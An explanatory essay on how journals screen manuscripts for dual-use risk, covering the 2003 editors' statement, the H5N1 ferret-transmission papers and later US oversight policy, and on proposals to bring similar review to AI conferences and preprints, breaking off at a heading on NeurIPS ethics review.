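# Dual-Use Pre-Publication Review at Journals as a Model for AI Research

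## How journals came to screen manuscripts for misuse, and how often it changes a decision

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Almost any finding about how a microbe causes disease fits that description, so US policy singles out a narrower class called dual-use research of concern (DURC). DURC is the small part of dual-use life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. The term comes from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that has advised the US government since 2004 but cannot forbid publication.

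Pre-publication review is a check of how people could misuse a paper's results, used to decide whether and in what form to release them. It starts from the assumption that the paper is sound, which ordinary peer review tests. Editors may publish the paper in full, refuse it, or redact it, which means publishing its conclusions without the details others would need to repeat the work. Since about 2003, some leading journals have voluntarily run such checks, mostly on papers about dangerous pathogens and toxins.

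### From the anthrax letters to the 2003 statement

US policy had long recognised only two conditions for fundamental research, open and classified. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003), a report for Congress, traces the rule to a 1985 directive from President Reagan. In the autumn of 2001, letters carrying anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and politicians began to scrutinise what biologists published. An Australian team had already reported accidentally making a mousepox virus that could infect vaccinated mice. In July 2002 a laboratory at Stony Brook, New York, announced that it had assembled working poliovirus from chemical sequences it had ordered. By then the White House had told agencies to check whether they were giving away information about weapons, and the Defense Department had drafted tighter controls on the research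 it funded.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the journals in question, pressed the National Academy of Sciences to bring the two sides together. An open workshop took place in Washington on January 9, 2003, and a smaller group of editors, scientists and officials met the next day. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, later described the meeting to the NSABB in a talk, *Dual-use results and scientific journals* (Campbell, 2005). People from the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security attended. He recalled that they wanted scientists to deal with the problem themselves and were not asking for new restrictions. But possible action by Congress "loomed large", and the editors were acting partly to prevent outside intervention.

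The group released its conclusions in Denver on February 15, as Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. Thirty-two people signed the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003), including the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, several government officials, and Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had made the poliovirus. Its operative rule is that when an editor concludes, as may happen on occasion, that the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential benefit to society, "the paper should be modified, or not be published." The signers also committed to publishing enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. Redaction removes that detail, and the statement does not explain how to reconcile the two commitments.

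In October 2003 a National Academies committee under Gerald Fink of MIT, who had signed the statement, supplied something closer to a checklist. It named seven kinds of experiment that deserve discussion before anyone performs them or publishes them in full. In general terms, these are experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
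- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

The NSABB later adopted a similar list as the basis of its own recommendations.

### What happens to a manuscript

Journals differ most in who has to notice the problem first. An NSABB working group (2010) found that *Science* required both authors and reviewers to alert the editors to any DURC potential, while *Nature* asked neither and relied on its own staff. Daniel Salsbury, managing editor of *PNAS*, writes in *Science Editor*'s *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research* that *PNAS* also asks authors to identify such work, and that ASM puts checkboxes on its referees' forms. If a referee ticks a box, the editor is told and joins the decision.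 Each arrangement can miss problems, because authors may not have thought about misuse or may prefer not to raise it, and an editor handling hundreds of papers may not recognise what a specialist would.

An editor who sees grounds for concern consults more senior colleagues and, if necessary, outside advisers. *Nature*'s system, as Campbell described it in 2005, drew on scientists with defence connections, some at US national laboratories and some at Porton Down, the British defence research site. *Nature* asked them an open-ended question about whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons. Because they usually judged the science as well, *Nature* treated them as referees and kept their names and advice confidential. Four senior editors, from the editor-in-chief down to the chief editor of the journal concerned, shared every such case among themselves.

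At first, the journal's editor and the chair of the publications board at ASM read each manuscript on a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. After the dispute over two bird flu papers in 2011–12, the society created a Responsible Publications Committee, in which experts from different fields discuss flagged papers at length.

Salsbury lists four possible outcomes: editors can publish the paper as it stands, publish it without the harmful details, publish it with an editorial that puts the work in context, or reject it. In practice they have almost always published in full, usually after asking for more detail on laboratory safety and often with an editorial, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018). Editors who met the NSABB in January 2011 agreed that methods sections should stay complete enough for others to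 repeat the experiments, which leaves little room for cutting. They also warned that an editorial can draw readers to a paper that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

*Nature* tells authors when security advice has informed a decision. The procedure ends if the journal rejects the paper. Campbell said that editors protected the author's confidentiality by default but could alert an agency at their discretion, and that no system existed for warning other journals. Editors at the 2011 meeting saw no way to keep a rejected paper from appearing elsewhere (NSABB, 2011). Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have since made it easier for a rejected paper to appear.

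Current written policies are broader. Springer's policy page, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, covers nuclear and chemical threats as well as biological ones. Springer requires authors whose work falls under dual-use regulations to name the authority that approved it. The publisher may send a manuscript to referees solely to assess the risk of misuse. It also reserves the right to correct, retract or remove a paper after publication, though removal is a weak remedy because anyone may have kept a copy. It expects to refuse an otherwise acceptable paper "only very rarely".

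On September 30, 2025, the World Health Organization brought together large publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare practices. The meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*, describes author declarations, expert review and escalation to senior staff, the same components as twenty years earlier. Participants still defined dual-use research differently. Their newer concerns were artificial intelligence, sensitive data and code, and publication outside journals, and they called for publishers to assess risk in more similar ways.

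### The milk paper and the question of who decides

The clearest early test came in 2005, with a paper Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu had written for *PNAS*. It modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin and asked which protective measures would help. By Campbell's account, an author had consulted the Department of Health and Human Services beforehand. The department advised against publication, but the author denied ever getting a response. *PNAS* followed its full procedure, and the referees approved the paper. The department then contacted the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal, only after a reporter had made contact. The Academy briefly held the paper and talked with officials.

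The department asked *PNAS* not to publish, because the information could help an attacker as well as a defender. Holtcamp recounts in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that the journal published anyway, with an editorial arguing that the public should know of the danger and that open inquiry ultimately makes people safer. Campbell thought the authors had considered ways of introducing the toxin that were neither new nor hard for a terrorist to discover, and that the analysis showed where protection was needed.

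Both sides had a reasonable case, but the decision was the journal's because it held the manuscript. The government's established way to withhold fundamental research was classification, and this paper was not classified, so the department could only make a request. Campbell concluded that there was no reliable way for researchers to raise an alert or for officials to answer one, and that officials without guidelines tend to be too cautious. Six years later, editors were still suggesting that the government find a way to tell them about actual threats. Without that information, editors have to guess at the harm when they weigh it against the benefit.

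### The record

Journals have never reported their decisions systematically. The sociologist Brian Rappert gathered some of the scattered figures in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), and Campbell and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale gave others in talks. Imperiale, a founding member of the NSABB, spoke at a workshop that the National Academies describe in *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

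| Journals and period | Manuscripts examined | Refused on security grounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM, to June 2005 | More than 500 on select agents | None | Campbell |
| *PNAS*, to June 2005 | More than 100 involving the highest-priority agents | None | Campbell |
| ASM, sample taken after the 2003 statement | 16,000 submissions, of which 3 had extra biosecurity review | Not stated | Rappert |
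| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions, of which 28 raised a flag | None | Rappert |
| ASM, to 2025 | Not stated | None, but some authors had to make changes | National Academies |

The two older ASM figures seem to cover different steps of the review. An editor and the board's chair looked at every paper on a select agent, but hardly any of these papers went to another referee for biosecurity. At the Nature group, about one in 2,600 biology submissions was flagged.

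An editor told an international meeting in 2008 that her journal had rejected two manuscripts, one on smallpox and one on anthrax, when it could not settle its concerns about misuse with the authors, according to Stuart Nightingale's letter *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015). The smallpox paper later appeared elsewhere. Elisa Harris (2016), an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, told a National Academies committee that she knew of no other rejections. She also cited two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin, which the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published in 2013 without the genetic sequence. Harris says the authors agreed to this. According to Rappert, the researchers themselves decided, after consulting federal agencies, to withhold the sequence until an antitoxin existed, and then got the journal to accept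 the omission. If Rappert is right, the best-known successful redaction was due more to the authors than to journal review.

In the disputes that became public, editors mostly chose to publish. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists papers on the 1918 influenza virus, two strains of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. *PLOS One* published the horsepox paper in January 2018 although several people had written to journals urging them not to publish it, according to MIT Media Lab's *a controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*.

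These figures all come from journals that had a screening procedure, which most journals lacked. Holtcamp summarises a survey in which the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues wrote to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that answered, 7.7% (about a dozen) had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. In another survey, in 2011, 11 of 127 editors had any experience of biosecurity review, and none had rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. Nearly three-quarters agreed that weighing such threats was part of their job, but nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one.

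### What a rejection rate near zero can mean

The simplest explanation is that few dangerous papers exist. Holtcamp describes two studies by investigators at the US National Institutes of Health that provide decent evidence for this. One team screened 3,444 annual progress reports from 2009 and flagged 2.9% as having some dual-use potential. The other read 734 registration documents from 2004 to 2008 and flagged 1.6% as possible DURC, but on closer examination found nothing that anyone could readily use to harm the public. Rappert counters that almost nothing came up even though the United States had put billions of dollars into biodefence research after 2001, much of it into the topics most likely to cause concern.

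Some of the screening may happen before submission. In a 2007 survey of US life scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed what they studied, whom they worked with or how they communicated their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those approached completed the questionnaire, and worried scientists were probably more likely to respond, so the true share could be much lower. Even a small share would mean that journals never see some work they would have refused.

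The figures would look the same if risky manuscripts were going unnoticed. Harris cites seminars with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008, very few of whom had considered that their research might be misused. One editor in Resnik's survey had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term, and another apparently took a "dual-use policy" to mean using two methods of peer review. Editors also judge one paper at a time. Rappert observes that a single paper seldom adds much to what is already in print, so a long line of work can reach a dangerous result without any one paper looking like the place to stop.

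Authors and editors are also reluctant to restrict papers, because authors need publications and editors see restriction as a threat to the sharing and replication of results. Harris notes that even the NSABB depends for money and staff on the agency that sponsors much of the research. Reviewers tend to take a paper's benefits for granted while demanding proof of its risks. Under American law, withheld results can lose their exemption as "fundamental research", and the authors may then need an export licence to share them with foreign colleagues. By the time a journal receives a manuscript, the work is finished and the authors can submit it elsewhere. Imperiale, who has spent two decades on the problem, told the 2025 workshop that the publication stage is "way too late in the process".

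The counts are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right. They are evidence against the fear, common in 2003, that security review would severely restrict what gets published, since the procedure flags one paper in thousands and refuses almost none. They don't show whether review prevents any harm. Refusals are probably the wrong thing to count, because review mostly leads to changes, and nobody has published how many papers ASM altered or what was removed from them. A better test would be to have people with security training re-read a sample of accepted papers without knowing how the editors had judged them.

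### A rule without a definition, and reviews without a public record

Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, objected in 2003 that the editors had adopted a rule for withholding dangerous information without defining what counts as dangerous. Even after studying pathogens for fifty years, he did not think he could judge that himself, and he considered it a political decision that editors should not make.

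The statement's signers wrote that some information should stay unpublished even though "we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". Campbell explained in 2005 that *Nature* asked its advisers an open question because nobody can anticipate the risks that are not obvious, and a fixed list would steer advisers toward the obvious ones.

Experience since then supports the editors' view of lists. The US oversight policy of 2012 covered 15 agents and seven kinds of effect. Horsepox was not among the agents, and in 2021 Musunuri and colleagues noted that the virus behind COVID-19 was not covered either. But Falkow was right that the open-ended rule would leave editors without a common standard. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the dual-use label had not clearly identified which research needs extra scrutiny. In August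 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still called for criteria on when to redact or delay. An editor can use a list like Fink's to choose which papers to read more closely, but not to decide what to do with them. The only answer to Falkow's doubt about competence to make that decision is better advisers.

If journals have to rely on editors' judgement, outsiders need a way to see how editors exercise it. Resnik (2010) argued in *Can Scientists Regulate the Publication of Dual Use Research?* that scientists can govern this area themselves, provided they commit to effective policies and a culture of shared responsibility. In a 2026 commentary in *Health Security*, Resnik argues that journals should be open about their reviews because public trust and accountability depend on it. He says earlier federal policies endorsed transparency but did not go far enough.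 He points to President Trump's executive order on the safety of biological research and a new National Institutes of Health policy on institutional biosafety committees, both of which make transparency a central aim.

As early as 2004, when *Nature* published a study of the 1918 influenza virus, critics objected that its risk assessment was neither transparent nor democratically accountable, as Campbell himself reported. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) proposes that journals print the reviewers' comments alongside such papers. But a frank security review could show a hostile reader which part of the paper matters. Publishing yearly totals of manuscripts flagged, changed and refused would avoid that risk and fill the largest gap in the record.

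## The bird flu papers of 2011–12 and the board that reversed its advice

In 2011 two research groups reported versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds. Until then nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted its own to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups.

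No government-wide rule required NIH to check the proposals for possible misuse. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that such checks became compulsory for federal agencies only in March 2012. The government therefore asked the NSABB for advice after it learned of the two submitted manuscripts, as Imperiale and Casadevall, who both sat on the board, recall in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. They think the board probably did not know what a problematic paper would look like until it saw these. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

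### From redaction to publication

In December 2011 the board advised publishing the conclusions of both papers without the details that would let someone else make the viruses. It feared a deliberate attack, and also that a full account would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely. It proposed sharing the missing details privately with scientists and health officials who had a real need for them.

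This advice delayed the papers by about half a year, but no redacted version came out. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), a report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, NIH accepted the advice in December and both journals held their papers back, although nothing required them to. Imperiale and Casadevall write that redaction proved unfeasible and that both papers appeared with full information.

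On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, which they later extended to about a year. In mid-February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a technical meeting where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The WHO supported full publication. The two researchers then revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the NSABB to review them again.

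The board met in closed session on March 29 and 30. Its members read the new versions, questioned the authors, and heard from influenza specialists, journal editors and security experts. The agenda also included a classified briefing. The members voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once the authors had clarified some scientific points. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, dated April 19, Collins (2012) announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

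### Why the board changed its mind

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant, near-term risk, or unless the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. In March the board's majority still thought that both papers raised dual-use concerns, but no longer thought that they met this strict test for restriction.

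The board's decision depended largely on how dangerous the viruses were. Kawaoka's had killed no ferrets. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that early accounts of Fouchier's had differed, and that *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Bruce Alberts, wanted the revised paper to make clear how lethal it was. Ferrets that caught the virus through the air had survived, and it had killed only animals that the researchers had directly given extremely high doses. The experiments had not changed since December, but the researchers now described them more clearly. The board's majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

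The majority also saw more benefit in publication than before. Unpublished evidence on how H5N1 was evolving in the field suggested that knowing which mutations mattered could help health officials assess circulating strains and choose vaccines to stockpile. Members also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information, and that this would damage the cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

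The six dissenters had seen the same evidence as the majority but disagreed about what it showed. They thought Fouchier's virus appeared as harmful as the strain it came from, which is often deadly in people, and that the manuscript would help someone misuse the work in the near term. They also doubted the benefit, because wild viruses might evolve along other paths, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They voted against releasing the paper's conclusions at all, a stricter position than the redaction the board had advised in December.

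Two critics explained the reversal differently. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought the research should never have been funded, told Butler and Ledford that the decision was practical, because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters and the director of CIDRAP, wrote in a leaked letter that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to produce a reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

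The votes suggest that members were judging the papers' content, because they split only over the paper whose virus looked more dangerous. If they had simply given up on redaction as impractical, or followed the officials' lead, they would have had little reason to treat the two papers differently. Osterholm's charge is harder to dismiss when applied to the majority's view of the benefits, which rested partly on unpublished evidence that outsiders could not check.

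The board also attached a condition that amounted to a small redaction. It advised that Fouchier's paper not include additional information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. CIDRAP thought this probably referred to a newer result, mentioned in Osterholm's letter, that Fouchier had described to the board but left out of the manuscript. Osterholm complained that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

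### Why redaction failed

Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research, known as NSDD-189, left the government no category between open and classified. Officials could hardly classify the H5N1 papers, because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories, one of them abroad, and editors and referees had already read the results. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that the government has more room under the First Amendment to restrict the results of research it has paid for, but that its authority may be limited even then.

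Authors and editors can still leave something out voluntarily, so NSDD-189 alone does not explain the failure. The larger obstacle was that the December plan depended on controlled access, which means giving sensitive material only to vetted people. The details were supposed to help health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating, and a redacted paper would have been of little use to them without a private channel for the rest. No such channel existed, and the experts at the WHO meeting concluded that nobody could set one up quickly.

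Export law also made it harder to share the details privately. American and Dutch rules both restrict sending certain sensitive information abroad, and the American exemption for fundamental research may not cover withheld results. Sharing the details with a few foreign scientists could therefore raise more legal difficulties than publishing them. In March 2012 the board again urged the government to build a system for controlled access, because it expected findings too risky to publish widely to appear soon.

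It was also too late to keep the main result secret. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," Ebright said. After the Malta talk and months of news coverage, anyone interested knew that the experiment had worked, and other specialists had some idea how.

The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool than the NSABB. It said Fouchier needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science*, because European rules on dual-use goods also cover technical knowledge. Fouchier replied that the rules exempt basic scientific research. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court so that it would not become a precedent. A district court sided with the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside without settling whether such papers need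 a licence. Export licensing is a crude way to control publication, since it applies only when information crosses a border. The National Academies noted that American export controls do not limit what US citizens tell one another inside the country.

### The botulinum paper, where redaction held

A year later, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* did go through with a redaction, leaving out the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin then called type H. The available antitoxins did not seem to work against it, and anyone with the sequence could have produced the toxin by standard techniques.

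Redaction was easier here for several reasons. The authors could remove the sequence, a single item, and leave the rest of the paper readable. They planned to release it once a treatment existed, so the secrecy had a limit. Health officials also did not need the sequence to track an outbreak, whereas with H5N1, the same details that might have helped an attacker made the work useful for surveillance.

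Even this redaction kept other laboratories from checking the finding or starting work on a countermeasure. Researchers who later tested the toxin found that existing antitoxin neutralised it after all, and the sequence is now public. If the antitoxin had not worked, the redaction would have delayed a treatment. Imperiale and Casadevall consider the withholding responsible given what the authors believed at the time, but point out that it also delayed verification.

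### US oversight moves to the funding stage

The government announced its new policy on March 29, 2012, the day the NSABB began its second review. Agencies now had to check proposals and existing projects that involved any of 15 listed agents. If a project looked risky, they could ask for changes to the experiments, agree in advance with the researchers on how to report the results, request a voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious-disease institute, said NIH had already finished its own check and found fewer than ten projects that needed further risk management. Ebright welcomed the policy but objected that nobody independent would check the agencies' decisions.

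A companion policy in 2014 also required universities and other research institutions to identify such work. The dispute resumed that summer after new papers of the same type and a series of safety lapses at government laboratories. The Obama administration paused funding for research that gives influenza, SARS or MERS viruses new or stronger properties, known as gain-of-function research. The first Trump administration ended the pause in December 2017 and had a panel at the health department review the riskiest proposals (Reason magazine, 2025). Critics thought these rules still allowed the most dangerous experiments.

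In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that combined the rules on DURC with those on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. Research institutions had already drawn up plans to comply with the 2024 rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

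The replacement came more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It replaces the list of agents with seven outcomes, most of them similar to the Fink committee's, such as making an agent more harmful or changing which species it can infect. Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. The ban would probably cover an experiment like Fouchier's. Where the risk is only potential, a single independent review body must first advise the funding agency. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

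The policy gives journals one advisory paragraph. They "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous gain-of-function papers, and editors "could consider" examining such manuscripts more strictly than in ordinary peer review. The provision that lets a project's safety plan include telling a journal about the work before submitting the manuscript may be more useful, because it would give editors the early warning they lacked in 2011. The ban covers purely computational research only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A government group will monitor work that combines AI with biology.

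The policy was not fully in force by late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list with entries up to mid-November, still showed that NIH's specific requirements were pending and that research NIH had identified as potentially dangerous was paused. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The ASM has warned that the rules will hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

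### Too late, or too restrictive?

People have drawn two opposite lessons from the H5N1 case, and the more common is that the review came too late. The NSABB drew this lesson in 2012, and the National Academies concluded in 2017 that intervening early is more appropriate and probably more effective than intervening at publication. A funder can ask for a different experiment or refuse to pay before any dangerous result exists. The NSABB was reviewing results that already existed and had no power to keep them private.

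Early review works only if someone can foresee the danger. A funder probably could have foreseen it in the H5N1 case, because both groups were deliberately studying whether the virus could spread between mammals. But the mousepox result of 2001 surprised the scientists who produced it, and a review of their proposal might well have found nothing. Imperiale and Casadevall argue that the official definition of DURC, which covers research that people can "reasonably" expect to be dangerous, requires a judgement that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot make. Much privately funded and foreign work also falls outside American funding rules, so some dangerous papers will reach journals without earlier review.

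Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University spoke at a 2025 National Academies workshop on computational biology, when H5N1 was spreading in birds and cows. She blamed gaps in scientists' knowledge of the virus on how hard the research had become. "There is a cost," she said, to putting barriers in the way of legitimate science. Some surveys also suggest that young scientists are avoiding the field. This evidence is thin, because nobody has shown which questions about H5N1 the blocked research would have answered, and the dissenters of 2012 doubted that laboratory findings of this kind would help surveillance soon.

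Pre-publication review probably did little of this damage, since it delayed only two papers, by about six months. The researchers' own moratorium lasted about a year, the funding pause of 2014 lasted three years, and the suspension that began in May 2025 was still in place at NIH in late 2026. If restrictions have left scientists less prepared for H5N1, the more likely cause is the controls on funding and experiments, which are the early controls recommended in the first lesson.

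## Proposals to extend the review to AI conferences and preprint servers

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences and on preprint servers, so a misuse review for their field cannot simply copy the journals' procedure. Most proposals for such a review date from 2018 to 2020, when the main worry was software that could write fake news or imitate a voice.

### The first proposals and the GPT-2 experiment

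In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) suggested that researchers decide whether to publish a new capability, and in how much detail, by asking what could happen if it became widely available. They noted that AI researchers can describe an achievement vaguely, outline the program, or release the code and the trained model with a tutorial. The less they release, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the work, which slows down criminals and honest users alike. For risky work, they raised the idea of an institution that would hold a paper back until defences were ready, while securing the researchers' credit for being first.

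OpenAI tried a version of this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible prose, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the computer-security term for telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. According to *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019), OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

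Some critics called the delay futile or a publicity stunt. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show how easily others could do the same. OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse", but Hagendorff doubted that its monitoring, which focused on online communities, would have caught private plans or skilled groups. The episode can't show whether staging worked, because misuse would have been rare if the delay had helped or if the model had never been very dangerous. The comparison with computer security was also loose, because a software company uses the delay to repair its product, and nobody had an equivalent repair for convincing fake text.

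In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) separated three choices that the debate over GPT-2 had treated as one: what to release, when, and to whom. They noted that few laboratories release everything anyway, often for practical or commercial reasons. Who decides therefore matters, because a company that decides alone can cite misuse as an excuse to keep valuable work to itself. They also thought that if far more dangerous systems were coming soon, the field should practise restraint early, whether or not current models required it, an argument that has held up better than the specific fears about GPT-2.

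Hagendorff wanted to give journal editors a say in publication by letting them reject a risky paper or require its authors to publish it late or in stages. He saw two gaps in this plan. Companies need not submit their work to anyone, and authors can post a paper online before an editor sees it. He quoted the typical answer from mathematicians asked whether they would publish a dangerous algorithm: "I would publish it on arXiv immediately."

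### A score that can hide the worst case

*Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2020) proposes the most detailed procedure. A conference would list the risks an AI model could pose and weight each by severity. Each reviewer would score every relevant risk from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply the scores by the weights and add up the results. The conference would average the reviewers' totals and, if the average exceeded a set threshold, could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter conditions.

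The weak point is averaging the reviewers' scores, which can hide a grave risk. If five reviewers score such a risk at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 1.8, and the paper ranks as safer than one that all five scored at 2, whatever the risk's weight. The reviewer who gave the 5 may be the only one who knows the subject. Adding up the risks causes a similar problem. Five trivial risks, each with a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 5, total 25, which is more than the 20 for one catastrophic risk with a weight of 10 and a likelihood of 2.

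The Montreal AI Ethics Institute concedes that its method could rate a dangerous model as low-risk, but considers closer scrutiny of every paper unrealistic. It advises publishers to track false positives, which are papers flagged needlessly, although missing a dangerous paper is the worse mistake. A simple fix would be to send a paper to experts if any one of its scores is high, much as the American Society for Microbiology's journals involve the editor when a single referee flags a paper.

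### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A score's usefulness also depends on how well reviewers understand what makes a result dangerous to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break that judgement into parts, starting from the fact that the same paper can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to prevent misuse. Their framework covers only the balance between these two effects, so a paper that helps misuse more than prevention might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

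How much attackers gain from published research depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and on whether they can use it. To use it, they must read and understand research, have whatever else an attack requires, and sometimes turn defensive knowledge to attack. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who benefits also depends on the form of release. A new idea mainly helps experts, code helps the less skilled, and a trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one.

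The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to distribute. The scale of the possible harm magnifies the result in either direction. These factors differ sharply between a software flaw and a pathogen.

| Question | A flaw in common software | A finding that would help someone make a new virus |
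|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Less often, because it takes scarce expertise |
| Could they use it? | Easily, if ready-made attack code exists | Only with laboratory skills and equipment |
| Would publication prompt a solution? | Yes, it shows programmers what to repair | Sometimes, if it guides work on a vaccine or drug |
| Does a good solution exist? | Usually, often within weeks | Not always; HIV still has no vaccine |
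| Can defenders spread it? | Yes, through automatic updates | Slowly, because people need individual doses |

The answers support telling the manufacturer about the software flaw first and the public soon afterwards. The virus finding is hard to use, which offers some protection, but publishing it may give defenders little they can act on. The balance can shift if researchers could develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

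Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing AI research often lacks the advantages of disclosing software vulnerabilities, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection is only a partial answer. The makers of Grover, a fake-news generator built to study the threat, found that the articles their detector missed were harder to catch afterwards unless they retrained it on many new examples. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring ordinary calls. Large platforms such as Facebook also employ AI researchers who could probably discover a useful defence themselves, so publication may do little to help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in "a significant fraction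 of cases".

Their examples are mostly fake text and speech, and the conclusion does not apply to all of AI. A tool that finds software flaws is closer to the first column of the table, and a tool that designs proteins or viruses is closer to the second. A conference applying the framework would therefore need both machine learning reviewers and reviewers who know the field where someone might misuse the result.

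The framework also rules out the argument, often made by researchers, that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that open release should be judged by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to that of closed models or existing technology. This test is sensible for a single release, but a field that judges only one paper at a time can reach a dangerous result in small steps, as Rappert observed of biology.

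### Ethics review at NeurIPS in 2026

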